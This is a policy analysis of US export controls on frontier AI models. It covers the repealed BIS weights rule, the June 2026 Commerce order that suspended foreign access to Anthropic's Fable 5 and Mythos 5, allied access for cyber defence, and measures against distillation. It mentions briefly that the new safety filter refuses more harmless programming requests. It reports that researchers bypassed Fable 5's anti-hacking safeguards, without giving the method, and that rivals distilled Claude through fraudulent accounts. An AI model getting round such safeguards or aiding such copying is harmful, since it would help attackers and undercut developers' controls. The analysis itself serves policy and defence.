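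For distillation, a rival needs only an account and the model's answers, and export law hardly covers this.

### The control on model weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. 100,000 H200 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take about a month to perform that many operations. BIS chose training compute because it roughly tracks a model's ability and developers fix it in advance, but the agency was open to better measures.

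BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to licences for sending model weights anywhere outside the United States and the 18 partners in the rule's top tier. It argued that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. Companies from the United States and those partners could still have stored their own weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards. OpenAI, for example, could have served Brazilian customers from a data centre in São Paulo.

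The control also covered models trained abroad. If a company in Abu Dhabi had trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips, the model's weights would have come under US jurisdiction, because BIS treated the chips as essential equipment for producing the weights.

BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none that had passed the threshold, and it judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since an adversary could download the open one instead. The control would have loosened as open models improved. In 2026 the best Chinese open models were four to eight months behind American models, so BIS would have controlled each new American model for roughly that long.

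While the control was not being enforced, companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury calls "risk-based decisions" about whether to follow it. BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Licensing does not stop theft, so the main loss was the security standards for weights stored abroad. Washington can still demand similar standards when it approves chips for a foreign data centre, but only one project at a time.

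### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which also set up a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software flaws. According to The Edge Singapore, the administration had said, including in an executive order, that it would not require licences for models.

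Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, especially against helping hackers. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to help organisations find and fix flaws in important software.

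On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend all use of its two newest AI models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls this the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Amazon's cloud business withdrew them for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

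Commerce began to relent two weeks later, on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that it was restricting its new model at the administration's request. At first, only vetted partners could use the model, GPT-5.6, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

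On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need an export licence. In return, the company promised to tell the government about malicious use, to search for security risks and repair them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

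Lutnick's mention of a licence suggests that Commerce had used BIS's power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in 2025. The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Under BIS's own view of hosted software, a foreigner who types questions into Fable 5 receives no export. The deemed-export rule adds little support, because a chatbot's users normally see no controlled technology or source code. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether the order was lawful.

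### What each side said

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. In public, a senior official complained mostly about Anthropic's response, saying that the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

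Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic called the bypass of the model's safeguards narrow and said other public models could do the same things without a bypass. It also said it had spent weeks before the release testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private specialists.

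Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in its later tests, eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It said that researchers at CAISI had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

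Anthropic had a large commercial interest in these findings, but others can check the main one because most of the comparison models are public. If it is right, foreign hackers could still get everything in Amazon's report elsewhere, despite the order. The government could fairly answer that somebody had bypassed the safeguards by the third day, and that nobody knew what the next bypass would allow. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a far broader bypass eventually.

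That would justify a short pause for everyone while CAISI investigated, but it is a poor reason to separate users by nationality, because an American criminal could use the same bypass. Commerce may have written the order that way simply because export law gives it power over foreigners but not over Americans.

### What the order did to firms and allies

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control indirect use as well as logins. Its example is a sales or programming tool that sends requests to the model in the background, perhaps after switching automatically to the newest version. A company in Ohio with programmers in Bangalore, or with an Indian engineer in its own office, would have to find every such tool and block or reroute it. The firm advised clients to prepare for similar orders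 on other frontier models.

The immediate damage was probably small, because customers had built little on a three-day-old model and could go back to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The larger harm is that foreign buyers must now plan for losing any new American model without notice.

The order made no exception for allies. Two days earlier, the British telecoms company BT had become the first UK firm to publicly join Glasswing (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits on the model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). That same week, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and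 defence against them. Citizens of the four countries other than the United States were then barred from the model that Anthropic considered the best at finding software flaws.

Officials and industry drew different lessons. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set up a transparent process for doing so. It said that treating every developer this way would practically stop new releases. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

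Changing supplier would not remove a foreign customer's risk of losing access, as the administration's request to OpenAI two weeks after its order to Anthropic showed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, mentioned in Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), makes the case harder to interpret because a customer could attribute the risk to Anthropic alone and buy from OpenAI instead.

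A Chinese open-weight model gives a foreign customer better protection against losing access, because nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the customer's own computers. Such a model is still weaker on the hardest tasks, and no developer monitors it for misuse. A German manufacturer might therefore keep paying for an American model and hold a Chinese one in reserve. The United States would keep the customer but lose some leverage, since the threat to cut off access would matter less.

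### How allies get restricted models for cyber defence

Anthropic chooses its Glasswing partners, but since June it has expanded the programme in coordination with the US government. All the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. Lifting the controls four days later removed the legal barrier for everyone else, but Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access for other partners, both in the US and abroad. A British or Japanese company waiting for Mythos 5 in July needed no export licence, but it could not start until those talks were finished, and unlike a licence application, they had no published procedure.

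Anthropic widened access in August by putting Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for finding flaws in a customer's software, and said the model would come to partners' defensive tools later. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand its scheme for verifying security professionals. Offering the model through a product can serve many more defenders than direct access, because the product can limit what they ask the model to do.

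In September the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access to Mythos 5 to test its hacking abilities and defences (The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026)). Britain was further ahead, since AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Access for one EU agency helps the Commission understand the threat, but it does not directly protect a hospital in Poland. For that, the hospital's software supplier or a national agency needs the model too.

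No export rule now lists the countries that qualify for access to the strongest models. The repealed control on model weights at least named 18 partners, so a Dutch company could tell whether it qualified. Under the June order, the same company had no more access than a Russian one.

### Policy against distillation

The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a month or two. A limit on each account's use would therefore catch few copiers and annoy many honest customers. Developers have to look instead for groups of accounts that share payment details or ask similar questions.

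Developers' terms of service forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model, but these terms are difficult to enforce against a company in China. Using false identities may also break laws on fraud and computer misuse. Trade-secret law offers weaker protection because it allows reverse engineering, which a copier can claim to have done. Copyright helps little because American law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author.

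Export controls have a similar gap. BIS put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. But under BIS's usual view of hosted software, the listing alone would not stop the company from using an American chatbot. American developers mostly block Chinese users through their own policies. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by businesses from China or other unsupported countries.

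Agencies could help most under NSPM-11 by sharing intelligence on who is behind suspicious accounts, since each developer sees only its own customers. Congress could also require developers to verify large foreign customers, as banks do. With such checks, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans in June. But someone trying to copy a model can still buy its answers through a verified company, and stricter checks would drive some honest users towards models they can download without proving their identity.

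### Comparing the ways to grant access

| Option | Security gained | Trust lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open sale with safeguards | Developers can detect misuse and close accounts, but some attackers will get through | Almost none |
| Tiers of trusted users | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model | Some, mainly among allies left out or kept waiting |
| Government-to-government access | Allied agencies can test the model and warn their own industries | Little with the governments included, more with private firms that must wait |
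| Temporary hold | Developers get time to repair a particular weakness | Little before release, a great deal once customers depend on the model |

Open-weight models from China limit what any of these options can achieve. The American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June had it for 14 to 18 weeks before Moonshot released the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. If ENISA began work when the Commission confirmed its access, it had three to seven weeks before that release. The delay used up most of the time in which the model could have given allies an advantage over attackers.

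Open sale suits models whose dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere, because refusing a customer only sends it to another supplier. For a model that is clearly better at hacking than the alternatives, tiered access is better, but every added user carries some risk. If each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of an intruder getting into its account in a given year, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 63%. This risk is far more acceptable than the risk of sending out copies of the weights, because a developer can close a stolen account.

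Government-to-government access works best as an addition to tiers. An allied agency can judge which of its country's power companies and banks most need the model, and it can handle classified warnings that Anthropic cannot share. But the agency is usually too small to check those companies' software itself.

A hold does the least damage before release, when no customer depends on the model yet. The June 2026 executive order provides up to 30 days for testing, but it is voluntary and does not specify what result would justify a longer delay. Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored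 low on at least the first two.

The companies should not do the scoring alone, since they lose money when the government delays a release. CAISI could do it with AISI and other allied institutes, which would give foreign governments a say before an order takes effect. Even then, Commerce would need to commit to a deadline and to an exemption for allied defenders. Otherwise, a foreign bank still could not know whether the next hold would last 18 days or six months.
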